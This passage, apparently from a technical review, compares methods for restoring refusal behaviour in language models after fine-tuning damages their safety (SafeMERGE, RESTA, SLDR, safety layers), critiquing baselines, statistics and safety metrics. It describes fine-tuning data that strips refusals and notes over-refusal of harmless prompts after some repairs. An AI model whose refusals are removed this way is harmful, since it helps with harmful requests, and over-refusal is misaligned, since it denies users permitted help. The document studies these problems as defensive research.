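| | Harmfulness on DirectHarm4 | 11.3 | 28.3 | 17.4 | 8.8 |
| Qwen-2-7B | GSM8K accuracy | 58.4 | 70.1 | 45.3 | 72.9 |
| | Harmfulness on DirectHarm4 | 18.2 | 25.3 | 15.8 | 8.2 |

Cosine beats distance by a margin so large that it's hard to trust. Llama-3.1 scored 42.1% after merging by distance, almost 32 points below the aligned model, which had no mathematics fine-tuning. Djuhera and colleagues don't explain this. Choosing the wrong modules shouldn't be enough to cause it, because at the usual mixing weight of 0.8, even merging every module would keep most of the domain update. The distance runs may have used a much lower mixing weight, or something else may have gone wrong, such as the model no longer putting its answers in the form the scoring program expected.

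The result also conflicts with Ao and colleagues' experiments. Their E-DIEM score is also a distance, yet deleting the ten modules selected with it cut attack success sharply, with little or no loss in summary quality. So the comparison shows only that one distance-based merge failed, not that cosine finds damaged modules.

Their other main finding is that merging as few as eight modules reduces harmfulness substantially in every model. On Llama-2, with updates of equal size and α at 0.8, that removes only 2.5% of the domain update. This might be because most of the damage is in the eight lowest-scoring modules. It could also be because the fine-tuned model was just outside Peng and colleagues' "safety basin", so that a small change to almost any set of modules could bring it back. Harmfulness falls further as the threshold rises, which both explanations predict.

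### Where other methods locate safety

If the drift score finds the modules that matter for safety, its choices should agree with those of methods that test safety more directly. Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, look for whole transformer blocks that distinguish harmful requests from ordinary ones. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Run pairs of prompts through the model and compare the internal activity at the last token, block by block. Pairs of ordinary prompts and mixed pairs look alike in the early blocks. In the middle of the model, the mixed pairs start to diverge, which gives a rough range.
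2. Scale the weights in that range up or down slightly, and count how many of 721 harmless but alarming-sounding prompts the model refuses.
3. Adjust the ends of the range until the effect on refusals is largest.

The base models showed no such divergence, so it seems to come from alignment training. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the procedure selected blocks 6 to 14 of 32. The model initially refused 169 of the harmless prompts, and scaling those nine blocks up by 15% raised the number to 297. Also scaling block 5 cut it to 189, probably because strengthening that block makes the model refuse less. Li and colleagues say instead that an unrelated block dilutes the share of safety weights, but scaling block 5 doesn't change how much the other nine were scaled.

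They then froze the selected blocks and fine-tuned the others on harmless conversations. As a comparison, they froze the same proportion of weights, chosen individually by Wei and colleagues' method. These are the shares of 520 harmful prompts that each model was willing to answer:

| Model | Aligned (%) | Nothing frozen (%) | Safety blocks frozen (%) | Individual weights frozen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
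| Llama-3-8B | 5.8 | 44.4 | 9.6 | 43.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.4 | 10.6 | 2.9 | 12.7 |
| Gemma-2B | 3.3 | 18.3 | 5.6 | 17.7 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.8 | 40.0 | 7.1 | 38.5 |

Freezing the blocks prevented most of the damage, and Rouge-L on the conversation task fell only for Llama-2 (from 0.270 to 0.248). Freezing other contiguous blocks didn't preserve safety. This is the best evidence that location matters, though it concerns preventing damage rather than repairing it. But when Li and colleagues added 200 harmful examples to 1,000 ordinary ones, Llama-2 answered 68.3% of harmful prompts even with its safety blocks frozen, compared with 93.5% without freezing, so changes in the remaining blocks were enough to remove most refusals.

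The drift score doesn't seem to favour the safety blocks. Ao and colleagues found that on Llama-2-7B it mostly selected modules near the beginning and end of the network, while the safety blocks lie between them. Both results can be right, because the blocks that recognise harmful requests needn't be the ones whose weights fine-tuning damaged, but the two can't both be a good guide to what a repair should change.

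*SLDR*, a more recent repair, scales one block at a time instead of a range. It counts refusals of harmless but alarming prompts with the block's weights scaled up and then down by 10% or 20%, and divides the difference by the amount of scaling. A positive score means that strengthening the block increases refusals. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the neighbouring blocks 12 and 13 had opposite effects, scoring −185 and +200. A contiguous range like Li and colleagues' could easily contain both kinds of block.

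The drift score can't make this distinction either. It lacks a sign showing which direction fine-tuning moved the weights, whereas SLDR's sign describes what a block does in the aligned model. Ideally, a repair would use both pieces of information.

The *SLDR* paper also compares its ranking with three other ways of scoring blocks. Panacea's statistic is the size of a weight change optimised to make harmful answers more likely, Targeted Vaccine's is the size of the gradient on harmful data, and Surgery's depends on attention patterns. Another method, *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025), picks out the single block whose scaling affects refusals most. The selections, with the strongest first for Llama-3.1, are:

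| Model | Method | Blocks selected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SLDR | 13, 12, 10, 8, 15 |
| | Layer-Aware Representation Filtering | 13 |
| | Panacea | 11, 9, 8, 12, 17 |
| | Targeted Vaccine | 0, 18, 19, 1, 16 |
| | Surgery | 0, 2, 1, 3, 4 |
| Phi-3-mini | Safety layers | 11–15 |
| | Layer-Aware Representation Filtering | 21 |

SLDR's top ten blocks include four of Panacea's top ten, four of Targeted Vaccine's and two of Surgery's. Two random sets of ten from 32 blocks would share about three on average, so the agreement is close to chance. SLDR and Layer-Aware Representation Filtering both choose block 13, but SLDR uses a scaling test taken from Layer-Aware Representation Filtering, so the two results are not independent. On Phi-3-mini, two methods that both scale weights and count refusals choose blocks that are far apart.

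All of these methods except the drift score depend on the model's behaviour or activity, and most of them examine the aligned model before any domain training. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) comes closer to measuring damage. It compares how far fine-tuning shifts each block's activity on harmful and harmless prompts, then trains simple classifiers, called probes, on that activity. After fine-tuning, a probe could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones with 98% accuracy, but a probe trained to predict whether the model would refuse did no better at any block than always predicting the more common answer.

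A loss that appears in every block does little to show where to intervene. Even a clear peak at one block wouldn't prove that its weights had changed for the worse, because damage in an early block also alters the activity in every later one. In Chhabra and colleagues' medical model, for example, almost all of the loss in the refusal signal came from earlier blocks.

### Whether the choice of modules matters

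SLDR's own repair gives some reason to doubt that precise selection is necessary. It trains a small LoRA adapter on 100 safe answers, but only in the blocks with the highest and lowest scores. A separate check of each prompt turns the adapter on for requests that look malicious. The researchers also trained the adapter in just one of the two blocks, and in all the blocks except those two. These are the results after fine-tuning on movie-review sentiment with 10% harmful examples:

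| Blocks retrained | Qwen2.5-7B: harmful answers (%) | Mistral-7B: harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 49.4 |
| Lowest-scoring only | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Highest-scoring only | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| All except those two | 0.9 | 0.2 |

On Mistral, every choice of blocks removed nearly all the harmful answers, and the two selected blocks differed from all the others by only one answer in a thousand. On Qwen2.5, the selected pair did better, though there was little damage to repair. Because the comparison is between two blocks and 26 or 30, it can't separate the effect of choosing well from that of retraining more of the network. It does show that retraining only the supposedly unimportant blocks can restore refusals.

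Accuracy stayed between 94.6% and 95.1% in all of these runs, but this is weak evidence about which blocks are safe to change, because harmless prompts normally bypass the adapter. A more informative test on Llama-3.1 turned the adapter on for every prompt. Accuracy on news classification fell from 84.3% to 72.7% even though the adapter covered only two blocks, so changing a small, carefully selected part of a model doesn't by itself protect domain skill.

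In their sparse-autoencoder work, Wang and colleagues also found that the choice of block made little difference. Safe and unsafe answers were much easier to tell apart in blocks 15 to 23 of Gemma-2-2B than in the first seven. Yet starting safety training from features in block 5 gave 95.4% safe answers, the same as block 15, while block 20 gave 96.2%. Using features from all 26 blocks gave 92.4%. This was initial safety training, so the results may not apply to repairs after fine-tuning.

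A random control would settle the matter for SafeMERGE. It would merge the same number of modules, chosen at random, with the same safety-tuned model at the same mixing weight. Djuhera and colleagues didn't run one. Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) ran a random control in *SafeGene*, but for a different selection rule. They train a safe LoRA update for every block, once per model family, and add the updates to domain models. To choose the blocks, they measure the average size of each block's activity on harmful prompts, subtract a multiple of its size on harmless ones, and keep the blocks with the largest difference.

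On Qwen2.5-7B, keeping 70% of the safe updates worked better than keeping all of them, and keeping less than 70% made the model less safe. At 70%, the model gave fewer harmful answers with the selected blocks than with random ones, and its accuracy on the domain tasks was similar. This is evidence that selection can help, but the test is weak because 70% is about 20 of the model's 28 blocks, and a random set of 20 would share about 14 with the selected set. The test also concerns where safe weights help most, while the drift score is supposed to find where fine-tuning did the most harm.

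*SafeGene* also tests Safe LoRA and SafeMERGE, using the same reference model for V but each method's default settings. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, Safe LoRA lowered the average rate of harmful answers only from 54.8% to 52.2%, while SafeMERGE lowered it to 42.0%. Their thresholds may have differed, but the telecom experiments, in which the two methods shared thresholds, gave a similar ranking. The weights a repair puts into the flagged modules therefore matter a lot, whether or not the score flags the right modules.

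A good control for the drift score would merge several random sets of modules, since some sets will do well by luck. Each set should have the same numbers of query and value modules as the flagged set, in case one type responds better to merging. Even so, 28 modules drawn at random from Llama-2's 64 would share about 12 with the flagged ones, which weakens the comparison. Merging the 28 highest-scoring modules instead would avoid this overlap. If that restored refusals just as well, the score would be adding nothing. These tests require no further training, only merging the models SafeMERGE already uses and collecting a few hundred answers per test.

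## Whether local correction keeps more domain skill than whole-model interpolation

Djuhera and colleagues make the main practical claim for selective repair, which is that merging only the flagged modules keeps more domain skill than merging the whole model and is at least as safe. Their results support this, and some results from other groups suggest the same. But almost every published comparison changes something besides the number of modules corrected.

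### What a fair comparison needs

Raw accuracy is a poor measure of what a repair costs, because the aligned model already had much of the skill. A better one is the retained gain, the share of the improvement from fine-tuning that survives the repair:

retained gain = (repaired − aligned) / (fine-tuned − aligned)

The share of the fine-tuning gain that remains after repair is 100% if the repair doesn't lower the domain score and 0% if the score falls to the aligned model's. The share can be negative if the repair also damages abilities the aligned model had, and it can exceed 100% if the full update was larger than necessary. It becomes very noisy when the gain from fine-tuning is small.

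A comparison of local correction and whole-model interpolation should take the safe weights for both from the same model. In Djuhera and colleagues' experiments, the aligned Qwen-2 gave harmful answers to 18.2% of the DirectHarm4 prompts, while the best safety-tuned copy did so for 6.8%. Interpolating with the aligned model is unlikely to get far below 18.2%, however well the method works.

Both methods should also get the same number of attempts at finding good settings. Every repair method has at least one setting, such as a mixing weight or a threshold, that controls its strength, and a weaker repair keeps more skill but restores less safety. If each method has only one reported result, the one that keeps more skill may just have been applied more weakly. The best test would vary each method's settings over their full range, plot skill against harmfulness, and compare skill at equal safety.

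### SafeMERGE against RESTA and RESTA-Instruct

Djuhera and colleagues compared SafeMERGE with two whole-model repairs, RESTA and RESTA-Instruct. RESTA adds a safety vector to the fine-tuned model. RESTA-Instruct, their version of Farn and colleagues' method, merges the fine-tuned model with the aligned model. The last two columns list RESTA, RESTA-Instruct and SafeMERGE, in that order.

| Model | Task | Gain from fine-tuning (points) | Aligned model's rate on DirectHarm4 (%) | Retained gain (%) | Repaired model's rate on DirectHarm4 (%) |
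|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | GSM8K | 4.7 | 5.0 | 48 / 69 / 91 | 7.5 / 9.5 / 7.5 |
| | PubMedQA | 17.4 | 5.0 | 11 / 53 / 98 | 5.8 / 8.1 / 8.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 4.4 | 11.3 | 9 / 74 / 106 | 11.9 / 13.5 / 8.8 |
| | PubMedQA | 4.4 | 11.3 | 30 / 68 / 105 | 10.3 / 14.2 / 9.1 |
| Qwen-2-7B | GSM8K | 11.8 | 18.2 | 20 / 93 / 124 | 18.8 / 17.4 / 8.2 |
| | PubMedQA | 6.0 | 18.2 | 37 / 82 / 112 | 18.5 / 17.6 / 8.5 |
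| Qwen-2.5-7B | GSM8K | 22.4 | 14.2 | 8 / 50 / 106 | 18.3 / 17.7 / 10.1 |
| | PubMedQA | 5.6 | 14.2 | 18 / 79 / 113 | 15.7 / 14.9 / 11.1 |

SafeMERGE kept the most skill in all eight cases. Its retained gain averages 107%, against 71% for RESTA-Instruct and 23% for RESTA.

The most useful comparison is Llama-2 on PubMedQA, because SafeMERGE and RESTA-Instruct ended with the same harmfulness rate, 8.1%. SafeMERGE scored 72.2% on the medical questions, keeping 98% of the 17.4-point gain from fine-tuning, while RESTA-Instruct scored 64.5% and kept 53%. The two methods use different safe models, but this matters less for Llama-2 because its aligned version was already fairly safe.

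The telecom experiments include a similar case with more test questions. On TeleQnA, Llama-2 had a harmfulness rate of 5.9% after SafeMERGE and 6.4% after RESTA-Instruct, but 400 prompts are too few to distinguish these rates. SafeMERGE kept 97% of a 22-point gain, while RESTA-Instruct kept 63%. Across the four models on TeleQnA and TeleData, SafeMERGE kept between 97% and 102% of the gain, RESTA-Instruct kept between 35% and 74%, and RESTA kept between 9% and 39%.

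The other models are harder to interpret. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1 scored 78.5% after SafeMERGE and 77.1% after RESTA-Instruct. That is a difference of only 1.4 points, though the retained gains are 106% and 74%. The gap on the same test was much clearer for Qwen-2.5, at 78.4% against 65.7%. But SafeMERGE was also much safer there, with a rate of 10.1% against 17.7%, and part of that advantage must come from its safety-tuned model.

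### Problems with the two baselines

The formula that Djuhera and colleagues give for RESTA-Instruct doesn't describe interpolation. It adds the aligned weights to the fine-tuned ones:

W_merged = W_finetuned + 0.5 W_aligned = 1.5 W_aligned + ΔW

Taken literally, the formula would enlarge every original weight by half and leave the domain update at full size. That would almost certainly wreck the model, yet the merged models score within 0.6 points of the fine-tuned models on IFEval and MMLU. Applying the formula only to the LoRA updates wouldn't explain the results either, because the aligned model has no update to add, so the merge would change nothing. The merge most likely averaged the two models with equal weight, which halves the domain update.

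RESTA-Instruct may be a heavy-handed form of whole-model interpolation. SafeMERGE kept 70% or 80% of the domain update in the modules it merged and all of it elsewhere, while RESTA-Instruct kept 50% everywhere. Djuhera and colleagues report that 0.5 was the best value for RESTA-Instruct, but they don't say how they weighed skill against safety when choosing it, and they tried no value above 0.5 for RESTA. Farn and colleagues chose from nine values separately for each model and task.

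The RESTA results look wrong in a different way. RESTA leaves the domain update at full size, and it removed only about a fifth of the skill gain in Bhardwaj and colleagues' LoRA experiments, but here it removed 52% to 92%. In most rows of the table, the repaired model is close to the aligned model in both skill and harmfulness, as it would be if most of the update had been deleted.

Part of the problem may be the sign of the safety vector. To build it, Djuhera and colleagues train a LoRA update on harmful data and "negate all harmful LoRA weights". A LoRA update is the product of two thin matrices, so negating both would leave it unchanged, because (−B)(−A) = BA. The merge would then push the model towards harmful answers. They report that plain linear merging significantly increased harmfulness on Qwen-2, although RESTA is meant to reduce it, while the version with DARE was safer but lost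 more skill. This doesn't prove a mistake, since they may mean an increase relative to the DARE version, but it is a good reason not to treat these runs as a fair test of RESTA.

### Merging every module

SafeMERGE includes a much closer comparison. With the threshold τ set to 1, it merges every module with the safety-tuned model, which makes it whole-model interpolation. The safety-tuned model and mixing weight are the same as in ordinary SafeMERGE, so only the number of merged modules differs.

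Djuhera and colleagues plot accuracy and harmfulness against the threshold for Llama-2, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2 after mathematics training. They don't give a number for the skill lost at τ = 1, but we can estimate it roughly if we assume that the loss is proportional to the amount of domain update removed and that all modules have updates of equal size.

For Llama-2, merging all 64 modules at α = 0.8 removes 20% of the domain update, while merging 28 of them removes 8.75%. On GSM8K, where the gain was 4.7 points, the expected losses are 0.9 points for the full merge and 0.4 for the partial one. That difference is about five questions in a thousand, far too small for this test to detect. On PubMedQA, the expected difference would be about 2 points, or ten questions out of 500.

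The same estimate helps explain the large gap between SafeMERGE and RESTA-Instruct on PubMedQA. Halving every update removed 47% of the gain, so shrinking every update by 20% should lose about 19%. Whole-model merging at α = 0.8 would then retain about 81% of the gain, compared with 98% for SafeMERGE and 53% for RESTA-Instruct. On these assumptions, more than half the gap comes from how strongly RESTA-Instruct merged, and the rest from merging every module. The share from merging every module would be smaller still if the last part of an update adds little skill, as Farn and colleagues' results suggest.

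Even the run at τ = 1 isn't quite fair to whole-model merging, because it uses a mixing weight chosen for selective merging. Merging every module at α = 0.9 would remove 10% of the domain update, almost the same total as SafeMERGE removes, and would add nearly as much safe update in total (the equivalent of 6.4 full modules, against 5.6). Djuhera and colleagues vary the threshold at a fixed mixing weight and the mixing weight at a fixed threshold, but they don't report a range of mixing weights at τ = 1, which would best answer the question.

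### LSSF against RESTA

Zhou and colleagues compare RESTA, which adds a whole safety vector, with LSSF, which adds only the part of the vector that lies in selected directions. Both methods change modules throughout the network, so the comparison tests the effect of limiting the correction to certain directions, not to certain modules. Each cell gives the results for the unrepaired model, RESTA and LSSF, in that order.

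| Model | Task | Domain skill | AdvBench prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | News topics (accuracy) | 0.86 / 0.69 / 0.85 | 4 / 51 / 100 |
| | Yahoo topics (accuracy) | 0.63 / 0.25 / 0.64 | 4 / 33 / 100 |
| | Medical answers (Rouge-L) | 0.53 / 0.27 / 0.50 | 11 / 91 / 99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | News topics (accuracy) | 0.91 / 0.92 / 0.92 | 9 / 99 / 100 |
| | Yahoo topics (accuracy) | 0.68 / 0.63 / 0.68 | 20 / 94 / 100 |
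| | Medical answers (Rouge-L) | 0.52 / 0.43 / 0.50 | 21 / 99 / 99 |

On Llama-3.1, RESTA was far worse at both skill and safety. Its 25% accuracy on the ten-way classification of Yahoo questions is so low that RESTA probably damaged the model's general ability as well as its new skill. On Qwen2.5, the methods tied on news topics, and RESTA lost 5 points on Yahoo topics. Retained gains can't be calculated without the aligned models' scores.

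RESTA's settings again account for an unknown part of the difference. Zhou and colleagues added the safety vector at full strength for every task, twice the 0.5 that Bhardwaj and colleagues used. For LSSF, they varied two settings and showed how skill and safety changed. A fairer test would add RESTA's vector at several strengths and compare LSSF with the version that refuses equally often. On Llama-3.1, such a version might not exist, since even with RESTA at full strength, the model still failed to refuse most AdvBench prompts after Yahoo training.

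Adding too much of a safety vector can reduce safety as well as skill. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a software library for repairing fine-tuned models, tested on a clinical assistant built from Llama-3.2-3B. One run used full-strength task arithmetic, which adds a scaled weight difference to the whole model. The model's refusal rate fell to 13.5% and its clinical accuracy to 20.7%. Zhou and colleagues' Llama results show the same pattern.

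### Tests by other groups

Marchenko Breneur and colleagues ran RESTA alongside Safe LoRA and their own CSULoRA, after training that included some unsafe examples. They used RESTA's usual strength of 0.5. It made both models much safer but cost more skill than fine-tuning had added:

| Model | Repair | IFEval (%) | Retained gain (%) | AdvBench prompts not refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 83.0 | 100 | 60.6 |
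| | RESTA | 66.5 | −76 | 5.2 |
| | Safe LoRA | 80.9 | 78 | 62.1 |
| | CSULoRA | 79.2 | 60 | 1.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | None | 84.4 | 100 | 48.9 |
| | RESTA | 63.6 | −163 | 6.5 |
| | Safe LoRA | 85.1 | 108 | 4.0 |
| | CSULoRA | 85.8 | 117 | 1.4 |

CSULoRA was safer than RESTA and kept more domain skill on both models, so the finer correction did better here. Safe LoRA also beat RESTA on both measures on Gemma, but on Llama it kept most of the domain gain because it failed to restore safety. Retained skill is no use if the model is still unsafe, so the methods have to be compared at equal safety.

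*SafeTune* comes closer to tuning the methods equally, because it calibrates each one separately. Training the clinical assistant on 8,000 patient-doctor consultations had cut its refusals on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 87.0% to 57.5%. Task arithmetic at a strength of 0.2 and the library's version of SafeMERGE both raised refusals to 72.0%. Clinical accuracy was 50.0% with task arithmetic and 53.1% with SafeMERGE. On a second safety measure, the refusal rate was 86.5% with task arithmetic and 92.0% with SafeMERGE. RESTA did worse than both on HarmBench refusals (60.0%) and clinical accuracy (46.5%).

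This result appears to favor local correction at equal safety, but it has two weaknesses. First, fine-tuning hadn't raised accuracy on the clinical test, so the scores measure only how well each repair preserved existing knowledge. Second, the SafeMERGE run used a threshold of 0.95. If the library calculates drift scores as Djuhera and colleagues do, that threshold would flag nearly every module, since an update unrelated to safety would score only about 0.71 in a square module. The local repair may therefore have been close to a whole-model merge.

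RESTA did much better in *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which tested repairs on eight public fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B. RESTA raised the average safety score from 50.9 to 56.7 and lowered the general-skill score only from 7.3 to 6.8. The paper's own method reached 59.3 on safety and kept general skill at 7.3, but the two methods tied on the overall average because RESTA did better on another measure. These small models had very little general skill to lose, since they started at 7.3 out of 100.

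These results make RESTA an unreliable stand-in for whole-model correction. The domain skill lost with RESTA ranges from zero to 38 points, depending on the model, the task, the strength of the correction and how the researchers built the safety vector. A method that beats one group's version of RESTA hasn't necessarily beaten a well-tuned whole-model repair.

Local repairs can also damage domain skill. In Arazzi and colleagues' tests across eight professional domains, models repaired with Safe LoRA, CSULoRA and Safe Pruning LoRA scored 65.6, 68.0 and 73.2 for usefulness. Models trained with safety data mixed in from the start scored 88.2, and the paper's own repair scored 87.4. The three local repairs also left the average attack success rate at 43% or higher.

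The two-block repair in *SLDR* cut accuracy on news classification by 11.6 points when it ran on every prompt. In a similar run, retraining on a single refusal without selecting particular blocks cut accuracy by 7.0 points. The two methods weren't compared at equal safety, since 0.1% of answers were harmful with the two-block repair and 4.1% with retraining. But the results show that changing fewer parts of a model can reduce skill more if the change to each part is large.

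The strength of a repair could also vary with the task. In *SafeGene*, Wang and colleagues criticise SafeMERGE for keeping its merging strength fixed across tasks, and they adjust the strength of their own safe updates. But they ran SafeMERGE and the other baselines at default settings, so their better results could come from the method, the recalibration, or both.

The comparison of merging rules in *Jailbreak to Protect* has a similar problem. Some simpler rules, including task arithmetic, produced slightly safer but less accurate models than the paper's own rule, so they might have matched it if applied at lower strength.

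### Which gaps exceed the noise

The size of each test limits how much these gaps can show. If two models score p₁ and p₂ on n questions, the standard error of the difference between them is

√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n]

This error estimate assumes that the two sets of answers are independent. Because both models answer the same questions, the true error is usually somewhat smaller, though differences between training runs would increase it.

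| Comparison | Test | Questions | Scores (%) | Gap (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeMERGE and RESTA-Instruct, Llama-2 | PubMedQA | 500 | 72.2 / 64.5 | 7.7 | 2.9 |
| | TeleQnA | 2,000 | 57.2 / 49.6 | 7.6 | 1.6 |
| SafeMERGE and RESTA-Instruct, Llama-3.1 | GSM8K | about 1,000 | 78.5 / 77.1 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| SafeMERGE and RESTA-Instruct, Qwen-2.5 | GSM8K | about 1,000 | 78.4 / 65.7 | 12.7 | 2.0 |
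| LSSF and RESTA, Llama-3.1 | Yahoo topics | 1,000 | 64 / 25 | 39 | 2.0 |
| LSSF and RESTA, Qwen2.5 | Yahoo topics | 1,000 | 68 / 63 | 5 | 2.1 |
| CSULoRA and RESTA, Llama-3.2-3B | IFEval | about 500 | 79.2 / 66.5 | 12.7 | 2.8 |

All but one of the gaps in the table exceed two standard errors, but the table includes some of the largest gaps in these papers. Of the eight comparisons between SafeMERGE and RESTA-Instruct on mathematics and medical questions, only Llama-2 on PubMedQA and Qwen-2.5 on GSM8K show gaps that large relative to their standard errors. The other six gaps range from 1.1 to 3.6 points. All eight favour SafeMERGE, which would happen by chance once in 256 times if the methods were equally good and the comparisons independent. The comparisons share models, so the true probability is higher, but chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

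The PubMedQA score of 64.5% is also odd, because a score on 500 questions has to be a multiple of 0.2%. Djuhera and colleagues may have used more questions or averaged several runs, and either would make the gap more reliable than the table suggests.

When fine-tuning added little accuracy, the share of the gain retained is measured much less precisely than accuracy itself. For Llama-3.1 on GSM8K, a standard error of 1.9 points is 43% of the 4.4-point gain, so the difference between retaining 74% and 106% of it means almost nothing. For Llama-2 on PubMedQA, the standard error is only 17% of the gain, so the difference between 53% and 98% is much harder to attribute to noise. Safety is also only approximately equal. The difference between two rates of 8.1% on 400 prompts has a standard error of 1.9 points, so one model could easily be a few points safer than the other.

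*SafeTune* reports a 3.1-point gap in clinical accuracy, which would reach two standard errors only with about 2,000 test questions. Its refusal rates are all multiples of 0.5%, which suggests they were measured on about 200 prompts. If so, the 5.5-point gap on the second safety measure has a standard error of about 3 points.

### Why uniform merging sometimes costs nothing

Farn and colleagues' results are the strongest evidence against the idea that whole-model interpolation sacrifices domain skill. In two of their twelve cases, fine-tuning improved the score by only about 0.001, so the percentage of the gain retained is meaningless. In the other ten, the merged models kept between 89% and 161% of the gain. The highest percentages come from small gains in coding, but some larger gains also survived in full. Qwen2.5 gained 41.8 points in reasoning and kept 102% of the gain after merging,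 and Gemma kept 109% of a 10.2-point gain. Llama's medical model kept 106%, while its harmful answers on AdvBench fell from 30.1% to 0.3%.

But Farn and colleagues chose the mixing weight based on domain skill, so the models were likely to keep much of their gain. The result doesn't show how much skill they would lose if the remaining harmful answers were also removed. Llama, for example, still answered 6.4% of HEx-PHI prompts harmfully after reasoning training and mixing.

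They also trained for much less time than Djuhera and colleagues did. Most of their models took 500 steps with eight examples each, or 4,000 examples in total. They had planned three full passes over the data but found that the models performed better at this earlier point. Djuhera and colleagues made six passes over GSM8K, about 45,000 examples, and two over PubMedQA, about 400,000. Both groups used the same peak learning rate, so the shorter runs probably moved each weight less. (Farn and colleagues adapted every linear layer and Djuhera and colleagues only the query and value projections, which makes the total size of the updates harder to compare.)

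When the fine-tuning update is small, local and whole-model correction should give similar results. If the model is just outside Peng and colleagues' "safety basin" and a light whole-model merge already keeps about 100% of the gain in domain skill, local correction can keep almost no more. It could still be safer at the same level of skill, or less safe if it leaves damage in modules above the threshold.

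The two approaches should also give the same trade-off between safety and skill when harm and new skill are spread across the modules in the same proportions. Suppose the flagged modules contain a share h of the harm and a share s of the new skill, and behaviour changes in proportion to the update. Shrinking the update in those modules by a fraction f removes fh of the harm and fs of the skill. The skill lost per unit of harm removed is s/h, compared with 1 for whole-model shrinking, so local correction is better only if h is larger than s.

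For example, if the flagged modules contain 80% of the harm and 40% of the skill, shrinking their updates by 62.5% removes half the harm and a quarter of the skill. Removing half the harm by shrinking all the model's updates would also remove half the skill. If the flagged modules instead contain 40% of each, local correction has no advantage, and it can't remove more than 40% of the harm even by deleting their updates. Adding safe weights can compensate for damage elsewhere in the network, which is one reason SafeMERGE can work even when the damage is spread out.

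Behaviour doesn't really change in proportion to the weights, but rough values for h and s would be easy to get by deleting the updates in the flagged modules, and then in an equal number of others, to see how much skill and harm each group contributes. Models with long training and large gains, such as Llama-2 after PubMedQA or TeleQnA, would be the most informative, because heavy uniform merging lost the most skill in them and a local repair could preserve the most.

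## What the safety tests of these repairs leave out

Comparing repairs at equal safety only makes sense if the safety score measures what people care about. Most of these papers report the share of a few hundred plainly harmful requests that a model answers. A model can pass such a test by refusing almost everything, and the test doesn't cover disguised requests or dangerous advice in reply to an innocent question.

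### How the measures go wrong

Keyword matching looks only for stock refusal phrases, so it counts gibberish as harmful and can miss real harm. *Safety at One Shot* describes harmful training data in which each answer opens with a refusal and then complies. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on this data raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 1.5% to 96.4%, according to a classifier that evaluates content. A keyword list would have counted many of the model's answers as refusals.

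Guard models judge content too, but they make their own mistakes. *TRACE* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used two kinds of judge to test models on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests. After a model was trained on 500 harmful examples, the guard models rated no more than 10% of its answers safe, but GPT-5.6 Luna, following StrongREJECT's own rubric, found that it had refused 58% of the requests. A refusal should count as safe, so either one judge was badly wrong or they judged different answers. The judges nearly agreed after the repair (100% safe and 96% refused), so the choice of judge mostly affects how large the improvement looks.

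Another experiment suggests that guard models, like keyword lists, can misclassify gibberish as harmful. When Li and colleagues trained their repair without ordinary task data, the model kept repeating the same few tokens, and its MMLU score fell to 24.7%, about the same as random guessing. The guard model rated only 3% to 5% of the repaired model's answers safe.

Smaller judging errors matter when two good repairs have similar results. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) relies on a judge whose agreement with human annotators was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. If harmful answers and refusals were equally common, the judge would disagree with the annotators on about one answer in ten. Errors of that size hardly affect a fall in harmful answers from 90% to zero, but they could easily reverse the ranking of two repairs with rates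 of 8% and 10%.

### Refusing harmless requests

A guard model classifies one prompt and answer at a time, so its results on harmful requests don't show whether the tested model would refuse harmless ones too. *SafeTune* therefore measures both the average refusal rate on seven sets of harmful requests and the refusal rate on a set of harmless prompts that sound alarming.

An experiment by Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues in *HyperSafe* (2026) shows why the second score is necessary. They built a filter that blocks harmful prompts, then trained a version without the penalty for blocking safe ones. This version looked slightly better on harmfulness alone, with the rate falling from 0.1% to zero, but average task accuracy fell from 61.6% to 48.9%.

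Evidence on whether selective repairs cause over-refusal is thin and contradictory. Chhabra and colleagues found that SafeMERGE made models refuse many more ordinary instructions, but in Djuhera and colleagues' main experiments, its IFEval scores stayed within half a point of the aligned model's in all eight cases. Neither test uses harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, where over-refusal is most likely.

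The results depend heavily on the strength of the correction. *Safety at One Shot* tested different strengths on a Llama-2 model trained to write database queries, with 100 harmful examples mixed into the training data. Harmful requests often succeeded at strengths below 0.8. Between about 1.0 and 1.2, the model was safe and kept its skill at the task. Above 1.2, it began refusing harmless requests and its task performance fell quickly.

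Other groups got much worse results from the same paper's main repair, which trains on a single refusal. Aliev and colleagues applied it to Llama-3-8B models trained on twelve different datasets. Harmful answers on one benchmark fell from 22.4% to 0.7%, but average task accuracy also fell, from 69.3% to 54.0%. On multiple-choice science questions, accuracy dropped from 86.6% to 18.8%, which is worse than guessing and suggests that the model often didn't choose an answer. Li and colleagues saw a similar drop on database queries, from 81% to 19%. The original paper reports almost no loss of skill, so the repair's effect evidently depends on details of the model or the training.

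### Disguised and adversarial prompts

Djuhera and colleagues exclude jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They say they are studying damage from harmless fine-tuning rather than deliberate attacks, and that attack tests need separate tools and closer checking of the answers. That is a fair limit for a paper, but anyone who deploys a repaired model will face both fine-tuning damage and deliberate attacks.

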